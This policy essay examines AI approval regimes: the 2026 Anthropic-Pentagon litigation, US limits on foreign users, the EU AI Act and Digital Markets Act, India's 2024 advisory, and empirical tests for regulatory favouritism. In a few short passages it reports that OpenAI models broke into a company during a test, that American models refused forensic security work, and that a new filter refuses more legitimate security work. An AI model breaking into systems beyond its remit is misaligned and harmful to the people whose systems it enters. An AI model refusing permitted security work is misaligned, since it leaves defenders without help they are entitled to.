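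Most of the facts are undisputed and appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the company had obtained a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

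At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or perhaps compel it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

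Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The California court ruled for the company on most points on 27 August. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to support. The Pentagon had by then backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models, and it conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other model of its kind. Its remaining reason was a lack of "trust", based on the company's criticism in the press. The court held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, that the government should have heard the company first, and that the designation was arbitrary.

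The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., took a different view of the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, holding that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the Act or the Constitution. One judge dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a risk. Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the full court on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November.

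The two rulings are compatible because they concern different statutes, but the courts also took different approaches to reviewing an official who cites national security. The appeals court asked mainly whether the decision lay within the secretary's powers. The California court accepted that it owed the government deference, then compared the government's stated fear of sabotage with its behaviour. Immediately after the designation, the Pentagon had continued negotiating a contract with the company and had told it "we are very close here".

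Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its main rival, OpenAI, signed a contract to supply the Pentagon's classified systems a day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. The California court had no objection to the Pentagon choosing another supplier, but it objected to penalties that went far beyond that choice. Officials seem to have wanted to make an example of Anthropic more than to promote OpenAI, although the effect on the market was much the same.

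### Foreign users and Chinese models

The June directive harmed foreign customers and an American seller, whereas protection ordinarily helps domestic sellers. It also gave foreign governments a reason to want their own models. According to Sobhan, some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI.

After the directive, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. An American company that sells AI services without knowing who its users are has to collect their passports or risk a shutdown like Anthropic's.

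Five Democratic senators argued in an August letter (U.S. Senate, 2026) that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. They note that a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June directive. They also write that OpenAI's models broke into a company during a test in July, and that the company had to use a Chinese model for the forensic work because American models refused to help.

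The share price is weak evidence, because many things move a stock. The second example is stronger, but it concerns the safeguards American developers put on their models, not limits on who may use them. The two are connected, because Anthropic regained its market partly by adding a filter that refuses more legitimate security work. Pressure of this kind can therefore make American models less useful even after officials have cleared them.

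In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead. This proposal is much closer to conventional industrial policy than the review of frontier models is, because it would exclude products by country of origin and reserve part of the market for domestic suppliers.

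Such a rule would leave officials little discretion, since a model's origin is usually easier to establish than its safety. The security argument is in one respect weaker than it was for Huawei's network equipment, because a customer can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending any data to the developer. Some risk remains, because a developer could train a model to censor certain subjects or write insecure code, and few customers would notice.

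### The case for the June restrictions and the case against

The administration's case is that the models are dangerous. Officials feared that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries would misuse them, and CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 partly supports this, since the company says the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. OpenAI's July incident happened after the June decisions, but it makes the fear look more reasonable in hindsight. The administration could also point out that it lifted the controls in less than three weeks, and that Congress had provided no power designed for this purpose.

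The restriction only partly addressed that danger. An order against foreign nationals is a sensible response to foreign spies but does nothing about American criminals, who could have used the same jailbreak. The order also treated Fable the same as Mythos, which had fewer safeguards.

Londoño opposes a formal approval regime, an "FDA for AI", but argues that the informal scheme may be worse. A drug regulator has to tie its decisions to specific risks and gives applicants some predictability. He adds that if Congress had set up the regime, officials would have to publish their reasons and allow appeals. In this case, the public learned about the jailbreak from the press. He probably overstates how much protection a formal regime gives. The makers of flavoured e-cigarettes got limited protection from one, though they did receive reasons and got as far as the Supreme Court. A formal review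 might also have taken much longer than 18 days.

The Center for American Progress shares many of these objections, but it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. That concession carries some weight from such a hostile critic. The Center objects to one president holding the power alone and in secret, after what it describes as a history of punishing opponents. It therefore wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

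In its statement on the night of the directive, Anthropic had already argued for something close to this, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Such a law would have required the Commerce Department to explain in June why Fable was too dangerous for foreigners to use while GPT-5.5 was not.

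## AI rules in the European Union, India and other countries

The European Union already has the kind of statute that American critics of the June restrictions want. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, specifies in advance which uses of AI need an assessment before sale, and companies can challenge the authorities' decisions in court. The Act rarely makes a company wait for approval, so officials have most of their discretion after a product is on sale. In March 2024, by contrast, India briefly required permission before release, with no statute defining which products needed it.

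### Self-assessment and outside bodies

The Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of products that already need an outside check under EU law, such as many medical devices, and their makers follow the usual procedure for that product. The rest are stand-alone systems in eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice. The Commission estimated in 2021 that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems would count as high-risk.

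In seven of the eight areas, the provider (normally the developer) assesses its own system. Article 43, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, calls this "internal control". For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own data, documentation and arrangements for human oversight against the Act. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database, and can start selling without waiting for official approval.

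The provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied official European technical standards. If those standards do not exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it must go to a notified body, a testing organisation authorised by a member state. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body examines the provider's technical documentation and quality management, and continues to monitor the quality management afterwards.

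The provider can pick any notified body, much as Tesla picked the Dutch vehicle authority, so a foreign company can avoid one it expects to be hostile. It cannot choose when it sells a biometric system to the police or to immigration or asylum authorities, because the public authority that supervises the market then acts as the notified body. A foreign supplier of police face recognition would therefore have more reason to worry about favouritism than a supplier of hiring software.

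Under Article 46 of the EU AI Act, a national authority can allow a high-risk system onto its country's market before the conformity assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of key industrial assets. A government could use this clause to help a domestic firm, though the permission is temporary and other member states can object.

None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the standards companies needed were late. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay helps both European and foreign sellers.

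It is still uncertain which systems count as "high-risk". A system in one of the eight areas is exempt from the requirements if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow clerical task. The Commission published draft guidelines for classifying systems at about the time of the amendment, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The provider first decides whether its own system is high-risk, and an authority that disagrees has to act against a product already on sale.

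The Act contains one mild preference for local firms. Member states must set up "sandboxes", in which companies test AI under official supervision, and have them running by 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Participants learn what officials will accept, as the Chinese carmakers in the Level 3 pilot did. Small companies with a registered office or branch in the EU get priority access, so a foreign start-up can qualify by opening a branch.

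### Duties without approval for general-purpose models

The Act's assessments are designed around particular uses. A hiring tool can be checked for unfairness to applicants, but nobody can list everything people will do with a large language model. Lawmakers therefore gave developers of general-purpose models separate duties with no approval step.

Industrial policy also influenced that choice. In November 2023, late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed that these developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had Mistral, a promising developer, and Germany had Aleph Alpha. The final Act was stricter than their proposal, but the episode supports von Thun's complaint that wanting European champions weakened the guardrails.

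Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties, including safety testing and incident reports. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will, but can release the model without waiting for a reply.

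The threshold is precise, but the Commission can depart from it. It can accept a developer's argument that a model above the threshold is not dangerous. It can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the quality of the training data, test results and the number of users. A developer that disagrees can go to court, but it must wait at least six months before it can ask the Commission to reconsider.

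The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand information, test a model itself and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which may cost far more than the fine. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €10 billion and a new model that would earn €4 billion over its life, with its earning power halving every six months. The largest possible fine is €300 million, while a three-month withdrawal at launch would cost about €1.2 billion. (The figures are invented.)

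On paper, the Commission can do roughly what the US Commerce Department did to Anthropic's Fable, but the European power comes from a statute written for the purpose, and the EU's Court of Justice can review its use.

The Commission also chooses whom to investigate. It has said that developers who sign its voluntary code of practice will face a lighter burden, and that others can expect more requests for information. Most large American developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused. The amendment expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A regulator that wanted to favour European firms could direct its requests at American ones, though the American firms could keep selling in the meantime.

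### The American complaint about European enforcement

American officials complain most about the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", treat their rivals and customers. The DMA does not require approval before sale, but it affects AI. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings about giving competing AI services the same access to Android phones that Google's Gemini has, and about sharing Google's search data with rivals, including chatbot providers.

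On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called the fine the latest step in an increasingly aggressive approach to American technology firms (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). He described the two actions on Android and Search as "de facto forced technology transfer", an accusation the United States had also made about WAPI. The comparison is imperfect because China made foreign chipmakers deal with 24 chosen Chinese firms, while the European measures could also benefit Google's American rivals, such as OpenAI.

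The complaint is mostly about which firms the rules cover. By 2024 the Commission had designated seven gatekeepers, five of them American, one Chinese and one Dutch (Booking). ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank that usually sides with the technology industry, argues that size thresholds and selective enforcement single out American firms. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that designated firms must share their intellectual property but may not use data that others generate on their platforms.

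The Commission has replied that the rules apply to every firm operating in the EU. In August 2025 its chief spokesperson, Paula Pinho, called regulating economic activity on European territory a "sovereign right" (Euronews (2025)). Another spokesperson said the last three decisions under the Digital Services Act, a companion law on online content, had been against AliExpress, Temu and TikTok, according to Devdiscourse's *EU rejects Trump's claim of unfair digital rules targeting US tech*.

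That reply is a better answer to the charge of anti-American bias than to the charge of protectionism, because all three companies are Chinese-owned and therefore also foreign. It has also been weaker since December 2025, when the Commission fined the American platform X under the same law. But the number of American gatekeepers proves little either, since most of the largest platforms are American. Better evidence would be a European company that met the thresholds but was not designated, or that broke the rules and received a light penalty.

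The dispute has since moved into trade talks. In April, Greer said the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's June report, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). A day after the Google fine, President Trump announced an investigation under Section 301, the American law that allows tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. *Trump threatens EU with tariff probe over Google, tech fines* (Hallam, 2026) notes that Trump wrongly said the EU had imposed its fines "without explanation". No formal notice opening the investigation seems to have followed.

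In October, Politico reported that Washington would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (quoted in Penfrat, 2026). The Commission had passed the message to member states and declined to comment. In a September interview with the Financial Times, its senior competition official, Anthony Whelan, had denied that geopolitical pressure was making Brussels abandon cases against American companies (as summarized by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet).

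If Politico is right, the American government is trying to use the Commission's discretion to benefit its own firms. When a regulator can choose whom to fine, a foreign government with enough leverage can bargain over that choice. The United States has also threatened European AI. When it warned of fees or restrictions on European services over digital rules, its trade office named Mistral among the companies that had enjoyed access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

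Unlike its wait in China, Apple's delay in Europe was its own decision. In June 2024 Apple said it would withhold Apple Intelligence from European iPhones that year because the Digital Markets Act (DMA) might require it to open the features to competitors. It released them in the EU in the spring of 2025. No authority had refused or delayed an application.

### Sovereignty criteria for cloud services

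The EU's clearest attempt to make a technical certificate depend on a provider's origin concerns cloud computing, on which most AI services run. Its cybersecurity agency began drafting a cloud certification scheme around 2020. Under some drafts, only providers with European headquarters and protection from foreign law could get the highest grade. France supported this requirement and already had a national label, SecNumCloud, that caps foreign ownership of a provider. The Netherlands and several other countries feared losing access to the best American services.

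Certification is voluntary under current law, but a public buyer can make it a condition of a contract. A rule in a cybersecurity certificate about where a provider is headquartered would therefore have worked like a tailored standard, since Amazon or Microsoft could not meet it by improving their security. A 2024 draft dropped the requirement, and the scheme then stalled. By January 2026 the EU had adopted only one cybersecurity certification scheme since 2019, according to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*.

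The Commission's January 2026 proposal for a new Cybersecurity Act would limit certification to technical risks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). In June, the Commission addressed sovereignty in a separate proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act. Member states would have to assess how sensitive their critical public services are and buy cloud services accordingly, using four levels of assurance. The criteria include the location of infrastructure, control of the software supply chain and cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

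These criteria respond to a real danger. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. *The Global Battle for Data Control* (Geist, 2026) argues that Washington combines that law with trade pressure on countries that try to move their data out of its reach. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American government. Anthropic's forced shutdown a year later showed that Washington could also cut foreigners off from a service overnight.

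Some of the criteria address that danger better than others. Control of the provider matters because a court order goes to the company. The data centre's location matters much less, since an American company must obey the order even if its servers are in Frankfurt. A location rule would mainly bring construction and jobs to Europe.

The proposal is more open than the earlier drafts, because it presents sovereignty as a condition for public contracts instead of a finding about security. Officials would still have discretion over which services need which level. The Commission expects only a small share of public-sector work to need the strictest level, according to Wired-Gov's *Europe's Technology Sovereignty Package*. But the law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that the Commission would also gain the power to extend the risk assessments to private companies in certain sectors, and that the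 EU aims to adopt the law in late 2027.

### India's permission rule of March 2024

In February 2024, a few weeks before a general election, an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and the answer embarrassed the government. The junior minister for electronics and IT, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said publicly that the answer broke Indian law. Google apologized and said that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

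On 1 March the ministry sent an advisory to internet platforms. Anyone who offered Indian users an "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI model needed the government's explicit permission and had to label the model's output as fallible. The platforms had 15 days to report what they had done to comply. The advisory did not define either term or specify how to apply, what an applicant had to prove or how soon the ministry would answer. Every large language model is unreliable some of the time, so officials could apply the requirement to all of them or only to those they chose.

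Indian founders and foreign investors protested at once. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that the permission requirement was meant for "significant platforms" and would not apply to start-ups, but the text contained no such exemption. He also described the procedure as insurance for platforms against consumer lawsuits.

On 15 March, two weeks after the first advisory, the ministry replaced it. The new version no longer required permission but kept the labelling requirement. Government guidelines published in November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for the time being.

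In most of the disputed approvals in telecoms and vehicles, officials could point to a category of product that the law covered. Here the ministry announced a duty for everyone, and three days later the minister decided in a social media post that it applied to significant platforms but not to start-ups. This distinction had an effect on competition that the advisory did not mention. Google was plainly a significant platform, while the Indian model developers Sarvam and Krutrim could call themselves start-ups. It was unclear which group OpenAI belonged to. If the rule had lasted, Google would have needed permission for a product that a domestic rival could release freely.

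There is little sign that officials planned to favor home firms. A political insult prompted the rule, and the exemption looks like a hurried response to angry founders. The ministry does not appear to have refused permission for any model. A government can evidently favor home firms by accident while correcting a badly drafted rule. Public criticism ended the permission requirement faster than a court could have, probably because Indian companies were among the critics.

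### Registration and certification elsewhere

Vietnam's AI law took effect on 1 March 2026. Providers classify their own systems by risk and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before putting medium- and high-risk ones into use. The prime minister decides which high-risk systems need certification by an outside body. That list determines how much pre-market approval there is, and the government can change it more easily than a statute. Foreign providers of high-risk systems need a contact point in Vietnam. The law promises state support for Vietnamese AI but does not set an easier assessment for it.

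Kazakhstan's AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the ministries responsible for each sector publish lists of "trusted" high-risk systems that have passed an audit. Being left off a list does not ban a system, but a hospital or bank might prefer a listed one, which would give the ministries some power over sales.

South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. Companies need no approval to launch a product. They decide for themselves whether it is "high-impact" AI and can ask the science ministry to confirm the classification. Public bodies are supposed to give preference to assessed products, whatever their country of origin. ITIF reports that South Korea committed, in its trade and investment deal with the United States, not to discriminate against American companies in digital services policy.

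Korea instead supports its own models through a public, state-funded competition to build a "sovereign" model. In January 2026 the science ministry eliminated Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, because its entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry openly judged the model's origin, and Naver could still sell it.

Russia goes furthest in explicitly singling out domestic products. Since 2016, public buyers have had to prefer software on an official register of domestic programs. A draft AI law that the digital ministry published in March 2026 defines "sovereign" and "national" models by where they were developed and who developed them. It would reserve sensitive state uses for approved "trusted" models and let the government restrict foreign AI services that break the rules. The draft is clear enough that a foreign developer could tell roughly how it would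 be treated.

### The regimes compared

The table compares these rules with the approval regimes for medicines, telecoms equipment, vehicles and AI elsewhere. The last column covers only the written terms of each rule, since officials can favour home firms under any of them.

| Regime | Who decides | Test | Time | Does the text prefer home products? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, e-cigarettes | FDA | "Appropriate for the protection of the public health" | About a year for the two liquid makers | No |
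| Japan, medicines | Health ministry and its drug agency | Safety and efficacy, formerly with repeat trials in Japan | Shortest reviews of six major agencies in 2024 | No |
| China, medicines | NMPA | Safety and efficacy, formerly with a separate Chinese trial | Median of 15.4 months in 2017–2021 | No |
| China, phones | Industry ministry | Network access licence, with security testing | iPhone 6 on sale four weeks late | No |
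| US, foreign-made routers | Pentagon or Homeland Security | "Unacceptable risks", plus a plan for American production | No deadline; first approvals after 22 days | Yes, by place of production |
| US, connected cars | Commerce Department | Chinese or Russian control | Case by case | No, but it excludes two countries' firms |
| EU, new vehicle technology | National authority, then Commission and member states | "At least an equivalent level of safety" | About 18 months for Tesla's Dutch approval | No |
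| China, driver assistance | National regulators | No published reasons in Tesla's case | 21 months between Tesla's two releases | No |
| China, generative AI | Provincial, then national internet regulator | "Core socialist values" and set questions | No deadline; usually two to five months | No, but registered apps must use a filed model |
| US, frontier models | NSA director decides which models count | Classified threshold | Up to 30 days before release to partners | No |
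| EU, high-risk AI | Provider; sometimes a notified body or public authority | The AI Act's requirements | No state review for most; applies from December 2027 | Only priority in sandboxes for small firms with an EU office |
| EU, general-purpose models | Commission, after release | Documentation duties; "systemic risk" | No wait | No |
| EU, public cloud (proposal) | Member states | Four assurance levels | Adoption expected in late 2027 | Criteria favour European location and control |
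| India, March 2024 | IT ministry | "Under-testing" or "unreliable" | No deadline; lasted two weeks | No; minister exempted start-ups |
| Vietnam | Provider; outside body for listed systems | Risk class | Notification before use | No |
| Kazakhstan | Sector ministries | Audit for "trusted" list | Listing not needed for sale | No |
| South Korea | Company; ministry confirms on request | "High-impact" use | No wait | No |
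| Russia (draft) | State bodies | "Trusted", "sovereign" or "national" status | Not yet settled in the March 2026 draft | Yes |

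## Telling favouritism from caution

Few approval regimes for AI state a preference for domestic products, so critics have to infer one from results, such as a foreign firm waiting longer than its domestic rivals or never getting approval. But a careful and honest official would often produce the same results. Officials know less about an unfamiliar company and may have to read its test reports in translation, so they have good reason to ask it more questions.

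Researchers who study drug reviews, border inspections and mergers have spent decades developing tests for favouritism. Each test can mislead, and most need more data than AI regulators publish.

### An honest regulator can favour familiar firms

The economist George Stigler argued that researchers should infer a regulation's real purpose from who gains by it. By this reasoning, if large drug companies get faster approvals than small ones, they have "captured" the regulator. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004) uses a mathematical model to show that this inference is unsafe. In the model, established firms get faster approvals even when no firm has any political influence.

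The regulator in the model wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public. Approving a dangerous product damages that reputation, and a recall does not repair it, so the regulator treats each approval as final. While it waits, trial results arrive and its estimate of the danger becomes more accurate, but patients who want the product press it to decide. It approves the product once the estimated danger falls below a limit. The limit is strict at first, when the regulator still has a lot to learn by waiting, and loosens as evidence accumulates.

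The regulator also learns about firms, because some are more careful than others and their earlier products reveal this. Carpenter measures the regulator's uncertainty about a product's danger as a variance, which shrinks during the review:

uncertainty after time t = 1 / (1/V + t/σ²)

Here σ² measures how noisy the trial results are, and V is the uncertainty at the start of the review, which is the sum of the uncertainty about the product and about the firm. The firm's share is 1 if the regulator has never dealt with it, and 1/(1 + M) if the regulator has approved M of its products and has no others under review.

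As an invented example, suppose the product's share of V is 1, σ² is also 1 and time runs in years. A newcomer starts at V = 2, while a firm with nine approved products starts at 1.1. If the regulator approved each product when its uncertainty had fallen to 0.5, the newcomer would wait 18 months and the other firm 13. In the full model, the decision also depends on how dangerous the product looks. A firm whose past products were somewhat worse than average can still be approved faster than an unknown firm, because the regulator has a better idea of what to expect from it.

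Carpenter compares large, old firms with small, new ones and does not discuss nationality. But a foreign firm entering a country is often new to the regulator there, however large it is at home, so it would wait longer for the same reason as other new firms.

Carpenter's model also gives an advantage to the first products that treat a disease. Patients who already have a treatment stop pressing for another one, so the regulator gains less by approving the second drug quickly. This assumption fits the behaviour of AIDS activists in the United States, who protested at the FDA's headquarters when they wanted a drug approved but chained themselves up at the New York Stock Exchange when they objected to the price of an approved drug. If home firms have already satisfied most customers, few people will press a regulator to approve a foreign latecomer quickly.

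Even an application that never gets an answer is not proof of bias. The regulator in the model cannot refuse a product, but it leaves some under review forever because the evidence never becomes good enough.

Carpenter suggests how to distinguish a cautious regulator from a captured one. If familiarity explains large firms' advantage, most of it should disappear when researchers compare firms that have submitted the same number of products. A firm's safety record should also affect how it fares. The equivalent check for foreign firms is to compare them with domestic newcomers. If a foreign newcomer waits much longer than a domestic one with a similar product, unfamiliarity with the firm is a poor explanation for the delay.

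### The first device of its kind

Regulators can be unfamiliar with a type of product as well as with a firm. Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first maker of a new type of high-risk medical device waited 34 per cent longer for FDA approval than later makers did. The difference was 7.2 months, which implies an average wait of about 28 months for first makers and 21 for later ones. An earlier version of the paper covered 847 approvals in 249 product categories between 1977 and 2007, according to OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015).

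Pioneering devices apparently took longer to approve because officials needed time to decide what evidence they wanted, not because the devices were technically harder to assess. Stern found that approval times had little to do with technological novelty, but fell meaningfully once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. Stern estimates that the delay adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market.

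The pattern is reversed for drugs, where early entrants have an advantage. Stern, quoted in FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, attributes the difference partly to drugs being "a relatively homogeneous category of products" that officials have regulated for decades. An honest regulator can therefore be slower with the first product or with later ones, depending on what is causing the delay, so the order of approvals is weak evidence of favouritism.

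It matters whether a delayed foreign product was the first of its kind. Tesla's city-driving software reached Chinese officials when domestic carmakers were already selling similar functions, so the pioneer's penalty is a poor explanation for its wait. It is a better explanation for Apple's, because Apple's phone model was in the first batch of on-device models that the regulator cleared.

### Comparing waits for similar products

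The most direct test for favouritism is to compare how long different firms wait for approval of similar products. If two drugs treat the same disease and offer a similar improvement, the applicant's identity should not affect the review time. Researchers use regression to control for differences between products, then check whether review times still differ between types of firm.

Carpenter reports that Mary Olson studied drugs approved between 1990 and 1992. After controlling for clinical factors and the priority the FDA had given each drug, she found that companies with more employees, research spending and FDA applications got faster approvals. GAO also found in 1995 that companies with more submissions had shorter reviews.

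Neither result shows that the large firms did anything improper. Olson thinks the FDA treated size and research spending as signs of a good product. Carpenter thinks familiarity speeds up approval even if the product is no better. If Olson is right, a large foreign company that spends heavily on research should do well from the start, but if Carpenter is right, it may have to submit several products before it does well.

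Researchers rarely see everything officials see, which weakens this test. Either a sloppy application or a biased official can lengthen a review, and two drugs for the same disease may raise different safety questions. Companies also choose what to submit, which may be why China's drug agency reviewed imported cancer drugs faster than domestic ones.

Studies of approved products also leave out those that failed to win approval. Carpenter cites a GAO estimate that the FDA rejects 40 to 50 per cent of new drug applications, but notes that nobody can know the rate for certain. If officials approve some of a disfavoured group's products promptly and refuse the rest, a study of approval times will not detect the bias.

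### Safety after approval

Researchers can also look at what happens after products go on sale. If an authority demands less of home firms, it will approve some home products that it would have refused from a foreign firm, and these should cause more accidents, recalls or side effects. Researchers can make this comparison without knowing what was in the applications.

The studies by Olson, GAO and Stern all measure time to approval, so they do not show whether the favoured products were worse. Carpenter writes that testing his explanation against Olson's would require data on the products' actual quality.

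The Volkswagen diesel scandal, which involved many cars that German officials had approved, comes closest to an example of favouritism. To test whether the officials favoured Volkswagen, researchers would have to measure emissions from the foreign cars that the same officials approved. If those cars were equally dirty, the officials were lax with everyone, or the laboratory test was too easy to cheat.

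The comparison can mislead because it uses averages, while favouritism affects the products near the limit. Suppose an authority's proper limit is a risk score of 10, but it approves home products up to 13 and foreign ones only up to 7. Nine home products score 4 and a tenth scores 12, while ten foreign products all score 7. The average home product on sale scores 4.8, so home products look safer, even though officials approved one that they should have refused. The comparison can also suggest favouritism where there is none. If an impartial authority applied the limit of 10 to everyone, foreign products would still look worse when most of them scored 9 and most home products scored 5.

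Serious accidents are also rare, so it can take years to record enough for a comparison, even with a fleet as large as the Dutch Teslas.

### Import refusals during a recession

If officials refuse more foreign goods when unemployment is high at home, protection is a more plausible motive, because a product's danger does not depend on the unemployment rate. Grundke and Moser (2016), in *Hidden Protectionism?*, applied this idea to the FDA's inspections of imported food, drugs, cosmetics and medical devices. They matched refusals to trade figures for 93 product groups from 170 countries between 2002 and 2014.

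The law gives the FDA more discretion over imports than over domestic goods. The agency has to prove a violation to keep an American product off the market, but it can refuse an import that merely "appears" to violate a standard. It inspects about 1 per cent of the imports it regulates. Most inspections are field exams, in which an officer checks the shipment mainly by its look and smell, and in the rest a laboratory tests a sample.

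The FDA inspected fewer than 140,000 shipments in 2008 and close to 280,000 in 2011, while American unemployment was high. Grundke and Moser estimate that refusals of goods from countries outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, rose by 4 to 6 per cent in 2008–2012, after controlling for rule changes that the United States had notified to the World Trade Organization. They found no significant rise for OECD countries. Refusals fell as unemployment fell, although imports had recovered.

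Grundke and Moser then estimated that, across all countries, a 10 per cent increase in refusals of a product from a given country reduced later imports of it by about 1.3 per cent. Poorer countries accounted for the effect, and it came from refusals made without a laboratory test, especially in the crisis years. Grundke and Moser suspect protection because officers have the most freedom in these cases. *Hidden protectionism?* (Grundke and Moser, 2019), the journal version, reports the same pattern.

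Their dollar figures are less convincing, and the percentage effects are a better guide. They calculate that a large rise in refusals (one standard deviation) would cost the average non-OECD country $2.8 billion in exports in the short run and about $5 billion in the long run. But by their own figures, non-OECD countries together sold the United States about $250 billion of these products a year, or roughly $1.7 billion for each of the 144 countries in that estimate. The average country would therefore lose more than it sells.

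The lack of a laboratory test is also weaker evidence of favouritism than it looks. The FDA refused more shipments for misleading labels or missing certificates than for contamination, and an officer can spot a missing certificate without a test. The FDA can also detain goods from a firm or country with a bad record until the importer proves that the goods comply.

The timing also has innocent explanations. Congress gave the FDA more money and authority after the financial crisis, and twice as many inspections will find more violations even if officers are no stricter. Grundke and Moser consider whether officers worked harder because other jobs were scarce, but point out that this would not explain why only poorer countries suffered. Targeting risky suppliers might explain that pattern, since the FDA uses past refusals to decide where to inspect. Grundke and Moser also cite research showing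 that the quality of American imports did not fall during the crisis, which makes a wave of worse products a less likely explanation.

The working paper concludes that the results are consistent with hidden protectionism but do not prove it. In a column for VoxEU, an economic policy website, the same researchers go further, writing that fears of protectionism were justified "after all". *How Do Import Refusals for Pathogen Violations Respond to a Recession?* (Rhodes, 2020) supports part of the pattern by finding that the mix of pathogens for which the FDA refused shipments changed significantly around the 2007–2009 recession. That could reflect a change in what officials looked for, but also in what Americans bought.

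I think the study makes a reasonable case that officials became stricter with goods from poorer countries during the recession. The evidence that they did so to protect American producers is much weaker, because it does not show whether refusals rose most where those producers were struggling or lobbying.

### European mergers and the buyer's nationality

Researchers can also compare decisions by the applicant's nationality, which works best when an authority publishes its whole record. The European Commission does this for mergers, listing the notifications and decisions on its website. Large companies must notify it before merging, and it normally has 25 working days for a first decision and another 90 for an in-depth investigation. Between 2001 and 2007 it received 2,145 proposals and cleared about 90 per cent of them outright. It investigated 81 in depth, of which it prohibited five and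 the companies withdrew 13.

The Commission had a reputation for protectionism, largely because in 2001 it blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, a merger of two American companies that American regulators had approved. Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, in *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (2018), examined more than 5,000 mergers notified between 1990 and 2014. They compared deals of similar size, controlled for many other differences, and found that the Commission challenged foreign buyers of European companies no more often than it challenged other buyers, and perhaps slightly less often. They write in ProMarket that they ran dozens of regressions without finding bias, though they accept that protectionism may play an occasional role.

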